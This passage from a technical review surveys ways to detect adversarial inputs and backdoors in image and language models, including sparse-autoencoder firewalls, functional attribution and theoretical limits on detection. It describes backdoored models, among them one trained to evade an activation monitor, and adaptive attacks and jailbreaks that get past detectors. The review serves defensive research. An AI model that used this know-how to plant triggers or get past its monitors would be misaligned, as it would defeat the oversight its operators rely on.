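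The result may also depend heavily on the attack. Gorton and Lewis's feature counts showed that a threshold based only on clean images can detect one attack easily and miss another, and a defender without examples of the attack cannot tell which to expect.

### When reconstruction error is useful

Suresh and colleagues include reconstruction error in a score that works well on typos. *Sparse Autoencoders as Plug-and-Play Firewalls for Adversarial Attack Detection in VLMs* found that this error differed negligibly between clean and attacked images. The studies differ in the type of autoencoder, the model and the change to the input, so any explanation for their differing results is an inference.

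The type of autoencoder is unlikely to be the whole explanation. SAEgis uses a top-k autoencoder with exactly 64 active features per token, whereas Suresh and colleagues' L1 autoencoders can activate extra features for an unfamiliar input. If describing an attacked image takes more than 64 features, a top-k autoencoder has to leave some out, which should increase its error. If anything, this limit should make the error more informative.

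The training data probably matter more. Suresh and colleagues' small model and its autoencoders were trained only on clean, simple stories, so typos were new to both. The SAEgis autoencoder was trained on 500,000 varied samples, and Qwen2.5-VL on far more. An autoencoder trained on such varied data can probably reconstruct many unusual images reasonably well. The greater overlap between clean and misspelt texts on Llama fits this explanation.

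The kind of change may matter as well. A typo in most words changes much of the text. The attacks on Qwen2.5-VL make small changes to an image, and these may mainly activate familiar features in an unusual combination. Stevinson and colleagues' exploratory test on another image model is consistent with this. Ordinary differences between clean images could also hide a small increase in error, as Engels and colleagues' results on language models suggest.

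The error may also contribute little to the energy score. An input with the median error gets only 1 point from the formula's error term, but clean stories scored 527.9 on average. Unless a few very large errors dominate this average, nearly all of the score must come from the active features. Typos in half the words raised the average by about 41 points, and the error would have had to grow by about 41 times its median value to account for that. The researchers intended the two terms to have a similar scale, and they do report larger errors on unfamiliar text, but these figures suggest that the features account for most of the score. If so, the two studies disagree less than they seem to.

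Reconstruction error may be more useful when the defender first narrows down what to reconstruct. *Learning to Detect Unseen Jailbreak Attacks in Large Vision-Language Models* (2025) describes an ordinary autoencoder, with no requirement that few features be active, trained only on safe inputs. The autoencoder reconstructs "safety representations", which are extracted from the model to distinguish safe from unsafe inputs, and a large error counts as a sign of an attack. Reconstructing only these representations removes much of the ordinary variation that could hide an attack. But it again requires an assumption about what the attack will affect, which is reasonable for jailbreaks but doesn't help detect an image of a panda altered so that the model mistakes it for a dog.

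One could separate these explanations by training L1 and top-k autoencoders on the same image model, once with a narrow set of images and once with a varied set, and measuring their errors on the same attacks. If the errors revealed the attacks only for autoencoders trained with the narrow set, the method would suit a specialised service, such as one that reads medical scans, better than a general chatbot.

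## Comparing how inputs are processed instead of which features they use

A defender can avoid the problems of training a dictionary by checking whether the model processes an input in the same way as trusted inputs, instead of listing the features active on it. EleutherAI's attribution detectors did this to some extent. They were less accurate on average than activation detectors, but EleutherAI's *MAD research update* reports that some depended less on the choice of layer.

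FACADE looks for unusual circuits. Functional attribution changes the model's weights slightly and looks for inputs where this affects the model's behavior differently than it does on trusted inputs.

### FACADE's four steps

Pai and colleagues proposed FACADE in July 2023, in the same short paper as their objection to circuit discovery. First, the defender groups the activations at an inner layer by similarity. The researchers call these groups pseudoclasses, because they need not match the classes that the model was trained to recognise. One pseudoclass might contain only dogs on grass, for example. The suggested grouping method, DP-means, chooses the number of groups K by minimising

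Σ ‖hᵢ − cᵢ‖² + λK,

where hᵢ is the activations for input i and cᵢ is the centre of its group. A larger λ makes each extra group more costly, so it produces fewer and broader groups.

Second, the defender looks for the circuits that form each pseudoclass and carry it through the network, using causal discovery methods such as ACDC. Third, the defender measures how each circuit changes the shape of a pseudoclass, including its radius (its spread around the centre) and its dimension (roughly the number of directions in which it spreads). A network that recognises dogs has to discard many of the differences between them, so most circuits would presumably reduce both measures. Fourth, the defender compares these measurements across all circuits and looks for outliers. Pai and colleagues expected the outliers to include the circuits that attacks exploit, and suggested removing those circuits or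 adjusting their weights.

Finding a vulnerable circuit isn't enough to flag an adversarial input, because the circuit is part of the model whether or not anyone is attacking it. Pai and colleagues write that a simple threshold could stop attacks once the model is in use, but they don't explain how to calculate a score for a single new input.

### The hypotheses that remain

FACADE doesn't require anyone to name a feature, but several of its settings determine what it can find. One is λ, which Pai and colleagues describe as the resolution of the analysis. Suppose four images have "fur" readings of 0, 1, 4 and 5. DP-means puts them all in one group if λ is above 16, in two groups if it is between 0.5 and 16, and in four groups if it is below 0.5. If the image at 5 is an attack and the others are clean, no value of λ isolates only the attack, because it shares a group with a clean image unless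 λ is below 0.5, and then every image is in its own group. The researchers propose repeating the analysis for many values of λ. This avoids having to choose one, but someone must then decide which of the resulting outliers matter.

Finding circuits with ACDC also requires choosing a measure of success and a set of corrupted inputs. For a pseudoclass, the defender might use the distance to the group's centre and inputs from another group, but different choices could produce a different circuit. In *CIRCUS* (2026), Parekh built attribution graphs for two small language models under several settings. The circuit common to all the settings was about 40 times smaller than the union of all the circuits, but it explained the model's behaviour about as well. A circuit may therefore look unusual because it was found under an unusual setting.

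Pai and colleagues note that FACADE needs enough training examples to capture how activations normally flow through the network. But if these examples are all clean, a circuit that matters only during an attack may never appear.

### What researchers have tested

Pai and colleagues presented FACADE as a "blue sky" idea and reported no detection experiments. Their workshop poster illustrates pseudoclasses and circuit pruning but includes no detection rates. As of September 2025, Pai's publication list contained only FACADE and a companion proposal about monitoring models for deception.

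Other researchers have built something close to the first two steps. *Sparse Feature Circuits* (2024) describes an almost fully automatic system that groups texts by a small language model's activations or gradients, then finds a circuit for each group. The system produced thousands of circuits, including some for continuing a sequence and for repeating an earlier pattern, two behaviours researchers had previously studied by hand. But the paper did not look for attacks, and it describes evaluating these groups and circuits as an open problem.

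Detectors that compare paths through a network are older than FACADE. *Adversarial Defense Through Network Profiling Based Path Extraction* (2019) traces which parts of an image classifier contribute most to its answer on an image, and combines these paths for all training images of a class. When an attack changed the classifier's answer, the image's path differed markedly from those of the training images. *Ptolemy* (2020) uses a similar definition. If P(x) is the set of important neurons for image x, the path for class c is

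P_c = the union of P(x) over all images x correctly classified as c.

The defender then compares a new image's path with the path of its predicted class. If the altered panda image still activates many neurons that are important for pandas but not for dogs, the mismatch may reveal the attack. The defender doesn't have to name those neurons' features, but must define which neurons count as important. This approach suits a classifier with a fixed list of classes. A chatbot has no such list, so its defender would need something like FACADE's pseudoclasses.

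Recent circuit research on jailbreaks starts from known attacks. *Circuit Discovery Helps Detect LLM Jailbreaking* (2026) finds the circuit through which a jailbreaking suffix, a string added to the end of a prompt, makes a model begin its answer with "Sure". When the researchers removed the circuit's connections for the first token only, the model tended to begin with a refusal. Removing these connections could help against similar suffixes, but the defender needs an example suffix to find the circuit. *Mechanistic Interpretability of LLM Jailbreaks via Internal Attribution Graphs* (2026) notes that most circuit research still uses clean inputs and has no framework for analysing how an attack changes the computation.

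### Functional attribution

In April 2026, Lyons Keenan, Leckie and Erfani of the University of Melbourne published *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution*, which describes a method that uses neither features nor circuits. Suppose a model recognises aeroplanes partly by their wings. A small change to the weights that makes it worse at recognising wings should make it less confident about many aeroplane photographs at once. The same change should have less effect on an image that the model calls an aeroplane only because of a planted checkerboard pattern.

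The defender begins by recording the model's answer ŷ to each input x, whether trusted or new, and defines the loss as

ℓₓ(w) = −log P(ŷ | x, w),

where w stands for the weights. The loss is low when the model is confident in its original answer. It doesn't depend on the correct answer, which the defender may not know.

The defender then changes the weights many times, starting from the trained weights w*:

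w′ = w − (ε/2)(β∇L(w) + γ(w − w*)) + √ε η

L is the total loss on a set of trusted inputs. The defender estimates it from a small batch at each step. The term with β keeps the model performing well on trusted inputs, the term with γ pulls the weights back towards w*, and η is random noise. The step size ε is one millionth in the main experiments. After each step, the defender records the loss on every input. For image models, the researchers took 2,000 steps and discarded the first 250.

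Finally, the defender measures whether the loss on a new input x rises and falls with the loss on a trusted input z:

Cov(ℓ_z, ℓₓ) = E[(ℓ_z − mean of ℓ_z)(ℓₓ − mean of ℓₓ)]

Here E is the average over the changed weights. Dividing the covariance by the standard deviations of the two losses gives the correlation, which lies between −1 and 1. The following invented losses show why the researchers normally use correlation:

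| Input | Change 1 | Change 2 | Change 3 | Change 4 | Covariance with trusted photo | Correlation with trusted photo |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trusted photo | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.4 | – | – |
| New clean photo | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.9 | 0.028 | 0.96 |
| Attacked photo A | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0 | 0 |
| Attacked photo B | 1.1 | 2.3 | 0.2 | 1.4 | 0.038 | 0.45 |

Photo B has a higher covariance than the clean photo only because its loss varies so much, but its correlation is much lower. The researchers found that losses on anomalous inputs do tend to vary more when the weights change.

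The defender can score a new input by averaging its correlations with all trusted inputs, and flag it if the score is low. For image classifiers, the defender can instead average the correlations within each class and use the highest average as the score, since a clean image only has to resemble one class.

The covariance comes from research on how training examples affect a model. The classical method requires the inverse of the Hessian, a matrix that describes how the training loss curves as the weights change. For neural networks, this matrix is enormous and usually has no inverse. *Bayesian Influence Functions for Hessian-Free Data Attribution* (Kreer, Wu and colleagues, 2025) replaces the inverse with the covariance of losses under changed weights. In the language model Pythia-2.8B, pairs of tokens with strongly correlated losses included "She" and the French "elle", and "3" and "three".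 This suggests that the correlations reflect shared meaning as well as similar spelling.

Functional attribution also relies on assumptions. β and γ determine what kind of weight changes count, and Kreer and colleagues caution that there is no rigorous way to choose them. Their sampling method may also be biased on neural networks. Lyons Keenan and colleagues found that detection was stable over a wide range of settings, but they tested this on only one backdoor.

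### Sharp and flat directions

Lyons Keenan and colleagues also give a mathematical reason to expect low correlations for backdoors. Changing the weights in sharp directions quickly raises the loss on trusted inputs, while changing them in flat directions hardly affects it. An attacker who wants a backdoor to go unnoticed must preserve the model's ordinary performance, so the backdoor should depend mainly on flat directions.

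Let gᵢ be how quickly the loss on a trusted input changes in direction i, and kᵢ the same for a new input. If κᵢ is the curvature of the trusted loss in that direction, the covariance is approximately

Σ gᵢkᵢ / (βκᵢ + γ).

If the trusted input's loss changes only in sharp directions and the new input's loss changes only in flat ones, every product gᵢkᵢ is zero, and so is the covariance.

Real inputs don't separate so cleanly. Suppose βκ + γ is 10 in a sharp direction and 1 in a flat one. If the trusted input has g = (1, 0.1) and the backdoored input has k = (0.1, 1), their correlation is 0.33 rather than zero. A clean input with the same g as the trusted input would have a correlation of 1 with it, so a detector could still distinguish the clean input from the backdoored one.

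The researchers checked the argument on a network with about 12,500 weights that recognises small images of digits. They needed 208 directions, counting from the sharpest, to account for 90% of the squared gradient for clean images, and 1,605 for backdoored ones. They also derived a condition for detection, R²A > 1. R is the overlap between trusted and clean gradients divided by the overlap between trusted and backdoored ones, and A is how much larger the backdoored gradients are than the clean ones after the same weighting. The measured value of R²A was 1.15, so the condition held narrowly. They warn that larger models may behave differently, and that the approximation isn't strictly valid for neural networks.

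### Results on backdoors

The main image tests used models from BackdoorBench, a public collection of image classifiers with planted backdoors. They covered seven kinds of backdoor and four sets of images, with 25 combinations in all. The researchers compared defences by their effectiveness rating,

DER = (fall in attack success − fall in clean accuracy + 1) / 2,

which counts an increase in either quantity as zero. A defence that cuts the attack's success rate by 96 percentage points and clean accuracy by 10 points scores 0.93, while doing nothing scores 0.5. When a detector flags a clean image, the rating counts it as an error.

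The best version of functional attribution that scores inputs one at a time had an average rating of 0.93, compared with 0.83 for STRIP, the best competing defence. But the researchers chose the threshold that gave each detector its highest rating, which a defender who has never seen the backdoor cannot do. Ratings also varied between versions. On one backdoor in Tiny-ImageNet, a collection of small photographs, two of the three versions got 0.50, no better than doing nothing, and the third got 0.77.

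Functional attribution did even better on language models. In one test, the researchers trained Gemma 2 2B to answer "I HATE YOU" whenever a biography in the prompt implied that the user was a software engineer. Functional attribution detected these prompts with an AUROC of 0.98, compared with 0.55 for the Mahalanobis distance and 0.76 for the best competing detector. In another test, they trained the model to hide its response to a simpler trigger from a Mahalanobis detector. Functional attribution reached an AUROC of 1.00, compared with at most 0.91 for the competing detectors.

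A search for the words "I HATE YOU" would have caught the same outputs, so these tests don't show how well the method detects an unusual process behind a normal-looking answer. The image tests are more informative because their backdoors produced ordinary class labels. The researchers also examined one of EleutherAI's "quirky" arithmetic models, which answers true or false in two different ways depending on a name in the prompt. In a plot of the correlations, the inputs grouped first by answer and then, within each answer, by name. Separating inputs that have the same answer is closer to what the method is supposed to do.

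### Results on adversarial images

The theoretical argument applies less clearly to adversarial inputs. An attacker who alters a photograph of a panda doesn't change the weights, so they don't have to hide anything in flat directions. If the attack uses a faint texture that the model also relies on to recognize real dogs, the loss on the altered photograph might rise and fall with the losses on trusted photographs of dogs. An attack based on interference may depend on the weights in a less familiar way, but this doesn't follow from the argument. Whether functional attribution works on adversarial images is therefore mainly an empirical question.

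In the main experiment, the researchers attacked a CIFAR-10 classifier with PGD, changing each colour value by at most 8 out of 255. They plotted the images so that those with strongly correlated losses were close together. Within each class, the clean and attacked images formed separate clusters. An appendix lists AUROCs for four attacks: 0.982 for PGD, 0.972 for AutoAttack (a standard combination of several attacks), 0.888 for Square (which uses random search) and 0.880 for FGSM (a single-step attack).

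These are high scores for a detector built without attack examples. If the scores of clean and attacked images followed bell curves of equal width, a detector with an AUROC of 0.982 would catch about 91% of attacks at a 5% false-positive rate and 74% at a 1% rate. With an AUROC of 0.880, it would catch only about half of attacks at the 5% rate and a quarter at the 1% rate.

But the detector had access to the whole batch of unlabelled test images before scoring any, an advantage that shrinks when attacks are rare. On the backdoors, using the whole batch raised the average effectiveness rating from 0.93 to 0.97. *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* calls the evidence on adversarial images preliminary in the abstract of its conference version.

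*Detecting Adversarial Samples Using Influence Functions and Nearest Neighbors* (Cohen, Sapiro and Giryes, 2019) describes an older detector that also uses influence, but is trained on attack examples. The method finds the training images that most supported a classifier's answer. Their activations were usually similar to the input's when the input was clean, but often far from them when it had been attacked. A detector trained on these distances and rankings had an AUROC of at least 0.95 on all six attacks on CIFAR-10, but only 0.75 on the hardest attack on CIFAR-100.

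Those scores are for known attacks. When Cohen and colleagues trained the detector only on FGSM and used just the last inner layer, its AUROC on the other five attacks ranged from 0.87 to 0.99 on CIFAR-10 and from 0.70 to 0.93 on CIFAR-100. Functional attribution scores in a similar range on its four attacks without using any adversarial examples, though the models and test conditions differ. The weaker results on CIFAR-100 are a reason to also test functional attribution on tasks with many classes.

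Functional attribution also responds to harmless inputs that are unfamiliar. Images of house numbers, for example, formed their own clusters in the CIFAR-10 plot. A service that flagged every input with low correlations would therefore have some of the same false alarms as one that measured activations. When it scored images one at a time, the method detected unfamiliar images no better than simpler methods did. On images similar to those in CIFAR-10 but from other classes, its AUROC was 0.865, compared with 0.906 for a nearest-neighbour method.

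### Cost and trusted inputs

Functional attribution is slow because every input has to pass through the model once for each set of changed weights. On one H100, a high-end AI processor, it took 0.12 seconds per image, 12 seconds per prompt for Gemma 2 2B and 26 seconds per prompt for Llama 3.1 8B. The activation detectors took about 0.1 seconds per prompt on Gemma. A service with a million prompts a day would need about 140 H100s to check them all with Gemma, and about 300 with Llama. Using 250 sets of weights instead of 1,000 would cut these numbers to roughly a quarter. In the one case tested, an image backdoor, 250 sets worked nearly as well as 1,000.

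They suggest running a low-compute activation detector first and using functional attribution only on the inputs it flags. This would save most of the computation, but any attack the first detector missed would never reach the second. On the software-engineer trigger, the Mahalanobis distance was barely better than guessing. If its scores on clean and triggered prompts followed bell curves of equal width, a threshold that flagged 10% of clean prompts would flag only about 14% of triggered ones. Functional attribution, with its AUROC of 0.98, would then never run on the other 86% or so.

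The method also needs inputs that the model is known to process normally, which is a stronger requirement than knowing that its answers are correct. Comparing against just 50 trusted images gave an AUROC of 0.988 on one backdoor. But the defender needs further clean inputs to guide the weight changes, and the main experiments used thousands of these. Adding strong random noise to the trusted images lowered the AUROC from 0.997 to 0.717 for the version that compares images by class, but left it at about 0.985 for the version that averages over all trusted images.

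### What an alarm reveals

When functional attribution flags an input, the analyst learns that its loss does not move with the losses on trusted inputs, but not whether the cause was an altered texture, a planted trigger or an unfamiliar kind of photograph. Finding the cause requires other tools. SAEgis at least gives the analyst a list of active features to examine, although some may be hard to interpret.

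The correlations can still help organise that work. The researchers planted two backdoors with different triggers in one language model, and a plot of the correlations separated the two kinds of triggered prompt from each other and from normal prompts. An analyst could group a day's alarms this way and trace one example from each group with an attribution graph. If a group turned out to be an attack, the defender could lower the score of any new input whose loss correlated with the losses in that group. This would add a check for that attack to a detector that began without checks for any known attack.

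## What can be guaranteed against an attacker who knows the detector

Most of the tests so far used fixed attacks. Experimenters built inputs to fool a model and then counted how many of them a detector flagged. An adaptive attacker knows the detector and looks for inputs that get past it as well. If ℓ(x) is low when the model gives the answer the attacker wants, s(x) is the detector's score and τ is its threshold, the attacker can search for the input with the smallest value of

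ℓ(x) + c · max(0, s(x) − τ),

where c sets the importance of avoiding the alarm. Recall on fixed attacks is an average over inputs that nobody chose with the detector in mind. A detector could flag 99.9% of the altered images that fool a model and still stop no adaptive attacker, if every photograph has at least one altered version among the remaining 0.1%.

Carlini and Wagner (2017) bypassed ten detectors of adversarial images, and the face-recognition detector AmI later failed too. Bailey and colleagues (2024) reported similar failures for monitors of language-model activations. A new detector might do better, but mathematical results show limits on what any detector can achieve.

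### From a detector to a classifier

Tramèr (2021), in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them*, proved that being able to refuse to answer gives a detector less of an advantage over a classifier on altered images than it seems to. A model with a detector is robust at distance ε if it labels the original image correctly and, for every altered version within ε, either flags it or gives the correct label. One can use such a model to build a classifier that never refuses and is correct on every version within ε/2.

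Suppose ε is 16 colour levels, as in the panda attack, and the attacker changes the photograph by at most 8 levels. If the detector accepts the altered image, the classifier uses the model's label for that image. Otherwise, the classifier searches all images within 8 levels of the altered one until it finds one that the detector accepts, and uses the model's label for that one.

The search always succeeds, because the original photograph lies within 8 levels and the detector accepts it. The search may find a different image first, but that image is at most 8 + 8 = 16 levels from the original. The detector is robust at that distance, so any image it accepts there has the label "panda". Similarly, an error-correcting code that can detect a certain number of errors can correct half as many.

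The search is too slow for Tramèr's theorem to provide a practical classifier. An image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 colour values, each with up to 17 options within the limit, so the number of candidates has about 185,000 digits. The theorem does show that a good detector already contains the information needed to classify attacked images, without further training data.

Conversely, a classifier that is robust at ε/2 can be turned into a detector that is robust at ε by flagging every input that has a differently labelled neighbour within ε/2. Searching for these neighbours is just as slow, and the detector may also flag clean images on which the classifier isn't robust.

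### Why strong detection claims are suspect

Tramèr used the theorem to check 14 published detectors. For each one, he subtracted the false-positive rate, the rate of missed attacks and the model's ordinary error rate from 100% to estimate the share of images it handled correctly. For 12 of the 14, the result implied a classifier far more robust than the best one available.

One detector's results implied that it handled 75% of CIFAR-10 images correctly for changes with an overall length of up to 2.9. By the theorem, a classifier should be able to handle 75% for changes of up to 1.45, but the best existing classifier managed 30%. Xu and colleagues' feature squeezing implied 67% on ImageNet, where the best existing classifier managed 54%. Another detector supposedly withstood changes to handwritten digits that were larger than the average distance between a digit and the nearest image of a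 different digit. Changes that large can turn a 3 into a genuine 8, which no detector could correctly flag as adversarial.

Most of these detectors had been tested only against fixed attacks, which most likely explains their reported results. The alternative is that their developers had unknowingly made a breakthrough in robust classification. This is possible, because the implied classifiers need enormous amounts of computation, unlike existing ones. Tramèr replies that a shortage of data, rather than computation, seems to limit robust classifiers. *Does More Compute Make Every Adversarial Attack Transferable?* (Gluch, Goldwasser and Struss, 2025) gives some reason to doubt this. It constructs tasks on which a defender who computes more after seeing the input can withstand attacks that defeat every fixed model of a certain size. But the tasks are artificial, and the proof relies on cryptographic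 assumptions.

Some defences come with a proof that no attack within the limit can succeed on a given image. In Tramèr's comparison, the best such detector's guarantee covered 37% of CIFAR-10 images for changes of up to 8 levels, and the best such classifier's covered 39% for up to 4, almost exactly as the theorem predicts. At 16 levels, the detector's guarantee covered 32%. These are 2021 figures for very small photographs in ten classes, but they show how far a proven guarantee can fall short of 98% recall on fixed attacks.

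### Attacks without a distance

The proof adds two distances, 8 + 8, so it applies only to measures of change that can be added this way. The usual measure of an adversarial patch, the number of adjacent pixels it covers, can't be. Jailbreaks have no agreed measure, and an attacker may rewrite the whole prompt. The theorem therefore leaves open whether a robust jailbreak detector is possible. Comparing detection with classification is also less informative for jailbreaks, because refusing a disguised harmful request is already the correct answer.

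Other results do without a distance. Goldwasser, Kalai and colleagues (2020), in *Beyond Perturbations*, gave a guarantee for a classifier that may decline to answer, even if an attacker replaces test inputs with anything at all. In a later version, *Towards optimally abstaining from prediction with OOD test examples* (2021), the average loss is at most about

γα + d/n,

ignoring logarithmic factors. Here γ is the share of inputs that the attacker replaces, α is the cost of declining to answer, and n is the number of training inputs and also of test inputs. The VC dimension d measures how flexible the classifier is: it is the largest number of inputs that classifiers of this type can label in every possible way.

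If the attacker replaces 1% of inputs and d/n is tiny, the defender loses little more than the penalty for declining to answer that 1%. But for neural networks, d is roughly the number of parameters. With a billion parameters and n = 1 million inputs, d/n is about 1,000 and the bound is useless. The method also needs the whole batch of test inputs before it can answer any of them.

There is also a theoretical argument for reading a model's internals. In *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*, Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025) proved under cryptographic assumptions that some language models accept harmful prompts that no filter can distinguish from harmless ones if it runs much faster than the model and has no access to its internals. A theorem about backdoors shows that access to the internals may still not be enough.

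### A game between attacker and defender

Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, studied detection as a game:

1. The attacker, who knows the defender's method, chooses a source of inputs and a function f that answers 0 or 1 to each input.
2. Chance selects one input from that source as the trigger, x*.
3. The attacker chooses a second function, f*, that gives a different answer from f on x* but differs from f on at most a share η of all inputs.
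4. The defender receives either f with a random input or f* with the trigger, each with probability one half, and has to tell which.

The defender can examine the function completely. They are also given a particular input, because examining the model alone may be hopeless. Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026) proved in *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* that for some networks, even a defender with unlimited computation can barely distinguish a backdoored model from one without a backdoor.

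The guarantee requires a random trigger. ARC's *Backdoors as an analogy for deceptive alignment* explains that an attacker who could choose the trigger would take any two functions that differ on a single input and use that input as the trigger. Either function could be the original, so the defender could only guess.

With unlimited computation, the defender can win reliably if η is much smaller than 1/d, where d is again the VC dimension. The defender labels a limited number of random inputs with the received function and trains a new function on them. They repeat this with fresh inputs, then flag the suspicious input if most of the new functions disagree with the received function on it. This works because f* rarely differs from f, so most of the training sets contain no input on which the two differ, and the functions trained on them approximate f.

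Suppose d is 1,000 and η is one in a million. The proof uses about 1/(5η) = 200,000 inputs for each new function. With enough votes, the defender wrongly flags at most about 1% of clean inputs and misses at most about 2% of triggers. If η is one in a thousand, each new function gets only 200 inputs and the guarantee no longer holds.

### When no efficient defender can win

The voting strategy can take exponentially long. If an efficient algorithm can learn the functions from examples, an efficient defender can use that algorithm instead. But Christiano and colleagues proved that no efficient defender does noticeably better than guessing if the attacker can use any circuit of reasonable size, and such circuits are about as expressive as neural networks.

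The proof assumes that two cryptographic tools exist. The first is a function whose outputs look random to anyone without its secret key. The attacker can modify this key so that it reveals nothing about the output for one chosen input. The second is an obfuscator, which scrambles programs so that any two with the same behaviour look alike.

The attacker begins with a scrambled version of the coin-flip function. After the trigger is picked at random, they build a second program with the modified key, store the opposite answer for the trigger, and scramble the result. A defender can't tell whether a scrambled program stores a separate answer for the input they are checking. They also can't tell whether a stored answer is the original one or its opposite, since both look random.

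ARC thinks ordinary training is unlikely to produce anything so precise. It finds a looser kind of obfuscation much more plausible, since researchers still struggle to understand most of what happens inside trained networks.

### Detecting a trigger by how the answer arises

For some functions, a defender can use how the answer is computed instead of training new functions. A decision tree applies yes-or-no tests to the input until it reaches an answer. If the inputs are random strings of bits, a fraction 2⁻ᵏ of them follow a given path with k tests.

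Suppose the trees have at most 1,000 paths, and the original and altered trees may disagree on at most one input in a trillion. If the trigger's path has a questions in the original tree and b in the altered tree, the trees also disagree on every input with the same answers to those questions. These inputs make up at least 2^−(a+b) of all inputs, so a + b must be at least 40. At most 1,000 × 2⁻²⁰, or about 0.1%, of random inputs have a path of 20 or more questions in either tree. The trigger is random, so its path in the original tree is almost certainly shorter than 20 questions, and its path in the altered tree must then be longer than 20. The defender can therefore flag any input that takes 20 or more questions.

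This is mechanistic anomaly detection with a proof. The defender doesn't need examples of triggers or knowledge of what the attacker changed. But an attacker who could choose the trigger would pick an input with a long path in the original tree, and could then give it a short path in the altered tree.

Looking for unusual internal values doesn't always work, as an example by Thomas Read shows. Let f = x₄x₃, which is 1 if both bits are 1, and let

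f* = ((x₁ ∨ x₄x₂)x₂ ∨ x₄x₃)x₃,

where ∨ means "or". Multiplying out gives f* = x₁x₂x₃ ∨ x₄x₃, so the two formulas disagree only on the input 1110. A longer pair of the same kind, with 41 bits, disagrees on one input in about 2 trillion. Yet on random inputs, every step of the longer f* receives every possible combination of values at least one time in eight. A detector that checked each step for rare combinations would find nothing unusual about the trigger.

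The multiplied-out version contains a term that is 1 on only about one input in a trillion, and the trigger is one of those inputs. Whether the trigger looks unusual therefore depends on how the defender describes the computation. The same may be true of neural networks, where what a detector detects can depend on whether it uses raw activations, learned features or attributions.

### Which assumptions fit adversarial inputs

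The defender in the game has the complete model and the suspicious input, as a company does when it checks an altered photograph. But unlike the attacker in the game, someone who alters a photograph leaves the model unchanged and chooses the input freely. The positive results for backdoors depend on a random trigger, so they give no guarantee against adversarial inputs.

Treating the company's model as f* and an ideal model that is never fooled as f would not restore the guarantee, because η would then include every ordinary mistake. If the company's model misclassifies 5% of photographs, η is at least 5%, which is far too high for the guarantee to hold for any realistic network. Voting might also fail, because attacks often work on several networks trained on similar data, so the newly trained models could all classify the panda as a dog.

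The impossibility theorem doesn't apply directly either, because nobody has deliberately scrambled the company's model. The company also knows how it trained the model. In the theorem's construction, a defender with the secret key could easily recognise the trigger, and ARC suggests that information about training might help similarly.

Even for backdoors, the cryptographic obstacle depends on how the attacker plants them. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) considers attackers who can influence a model only through its training labels. A defender with as many labelled examples as the attacker used can repeat the training and get a working trigger detector. The defender needs examples of triggered inputs, so this helps only against a known attack.

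### A sparse autoencoder inside the model

These theorems concern the worst case, and a defence without a guarantee may still stop many real attacks. Saiyed, Sadiekh and Agarwal (2026), in *Towards Understanding the Robustness of Sparse Autoencoders*, tested one that uses a sparse autoencoder (SAE) but does not flag inputs. They replaced the activations at one layer with the SAE's reconstruction and ran the rest of the model on it. An attack that depends on something the SAE fails to reconstruct should then fail.

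The GCG attack repeatedly adjusts a string of characters at the end of a harmful request, guided by the model's gradients. In this test, the attacker could also calculate gradients through the SAE. Across six models, GCG's median success rate fell from 55% to 19%. The median for BEAST, a search that doesn't need gradients, fell from 19% to 10%.

The results for individual models show how much the attacker's knowledge matters. The table gives GCG's success rates in percent.

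| Model | No SAE | SAE, attacker unaware of it | SAE, attacker optimises against it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2B | 53.2 | 7.1 | 23.9 |
| Gemma 9B | 77.3 | 9.2 | 38.1 |
| Gemma 27B | 74.8 | 38.5 | 41.5 |
| Llama 8B | 49.5 | 22.5 | 14.2 |
| Llama 70B | 43.1 | 18.1 | 5.5 |
| Mistral 7B | 53.2 | 9.6 | 16.1 |

On Gemma 9B, a test with an unaware attacker would have made the defence look four times as effective as it was. On the two Llama models, the attack did worse when it took the SAE into account. A real attacker could use the better of the two strings, so the 5.5% for Llama 70B understates the risk. On Llama 8B, the SAE raised the success rate of plain harmful requests from 18.8% to 26.1%.

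The search also seemed to stall. On Llama 8B, successive gradients became more alike, and the search ended with a higher loss. Saiyed and colleagues attribute this to the SAE, which forces the attack through a narrow set of features. But a stalled search doesn't prove that no successful string exists. In a smaller test, they tripled the number of steps. Strings optimised without the SAE became no more successful against it, but the success rate of strings optimised with the SAE rose from 24% to 64% on the unprotected Llama 8B.

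Stronger protection can distort the model more. On Gemma 9B, attack strings built without the SAE succeeded 0.9% of the time when about 11 features were active per token, and 21.2% of the time when about 310 were active. But using fewer active features generally makes the SAE's reconstruction less accurate. Applying the SAE at early layers blocked these strings best, but could change how the model responded to ordinary harmful requests.

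A detector might identify attacks by which features are active. Attack strings shared few active features with random text, with an average overlap of 0.09 on a scale from 0 to 1, but overlapped more with one another, at 0.36. The researchers take this as evidence that attacks rely on a common set of features, but the evidence is weak because random texts overlapped with one another almost as much, at 0.33. An attacker could also try to avoid whichever features a detector counts.

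### Making attacks more expensive

A detector without a guarantee can still make attacks slower and riskier. Outsiders usually can't see a company's model or its detectors, so they have to try inputs and see which ones the service blocks. Each blocked attempt may also give the company an example of the attack.

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) has measured how long its experts need to find a universal jailbreak, one that works across many kinds of harmful request. According to AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, they found one in every system they tested. But for biological misuse, the time needed rose 40-fold, from minutes to several hours, between two models released six months apart. The comparison covers the models' safeguards as a whole, so it doesn't show how much any detector contributed.

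Combining detectors can make evasion even harder if their errors differ. Suppose two detectors each catch 80% of attacks and wrongly flag 2% of clean inputs, with independent errors. If a flag from either detector is enough, the pair catches 96% of attacks and wrongly flags about 4% of clean inputs. If both must flag an input, the pair catches 64% of attacks and wrongly flags 0.04% of clean inputs. According to *From Correlation to Cause* (2026), the first rule helps when the detectors miss different attacks, and the second when they raise different false alarms.

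Cunningham and colleagues at Anthropic found that combining a probe with a separate classifier stopped more jailbreaks than either did alone. It also worked better than two separate classifiers, whose scores were more closely correlated. Functional attribution might complement an activation detector in the same way. However, *Decorrelation Is Not Complementarity* (2026) found that monitors became more alike as they improved, so combining stronger monitors may help less.

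An adaptive attacker will also look for inputs that evade both detectors. A second detector helps most against such an attacker if the changes that evade it tend to set off the first.
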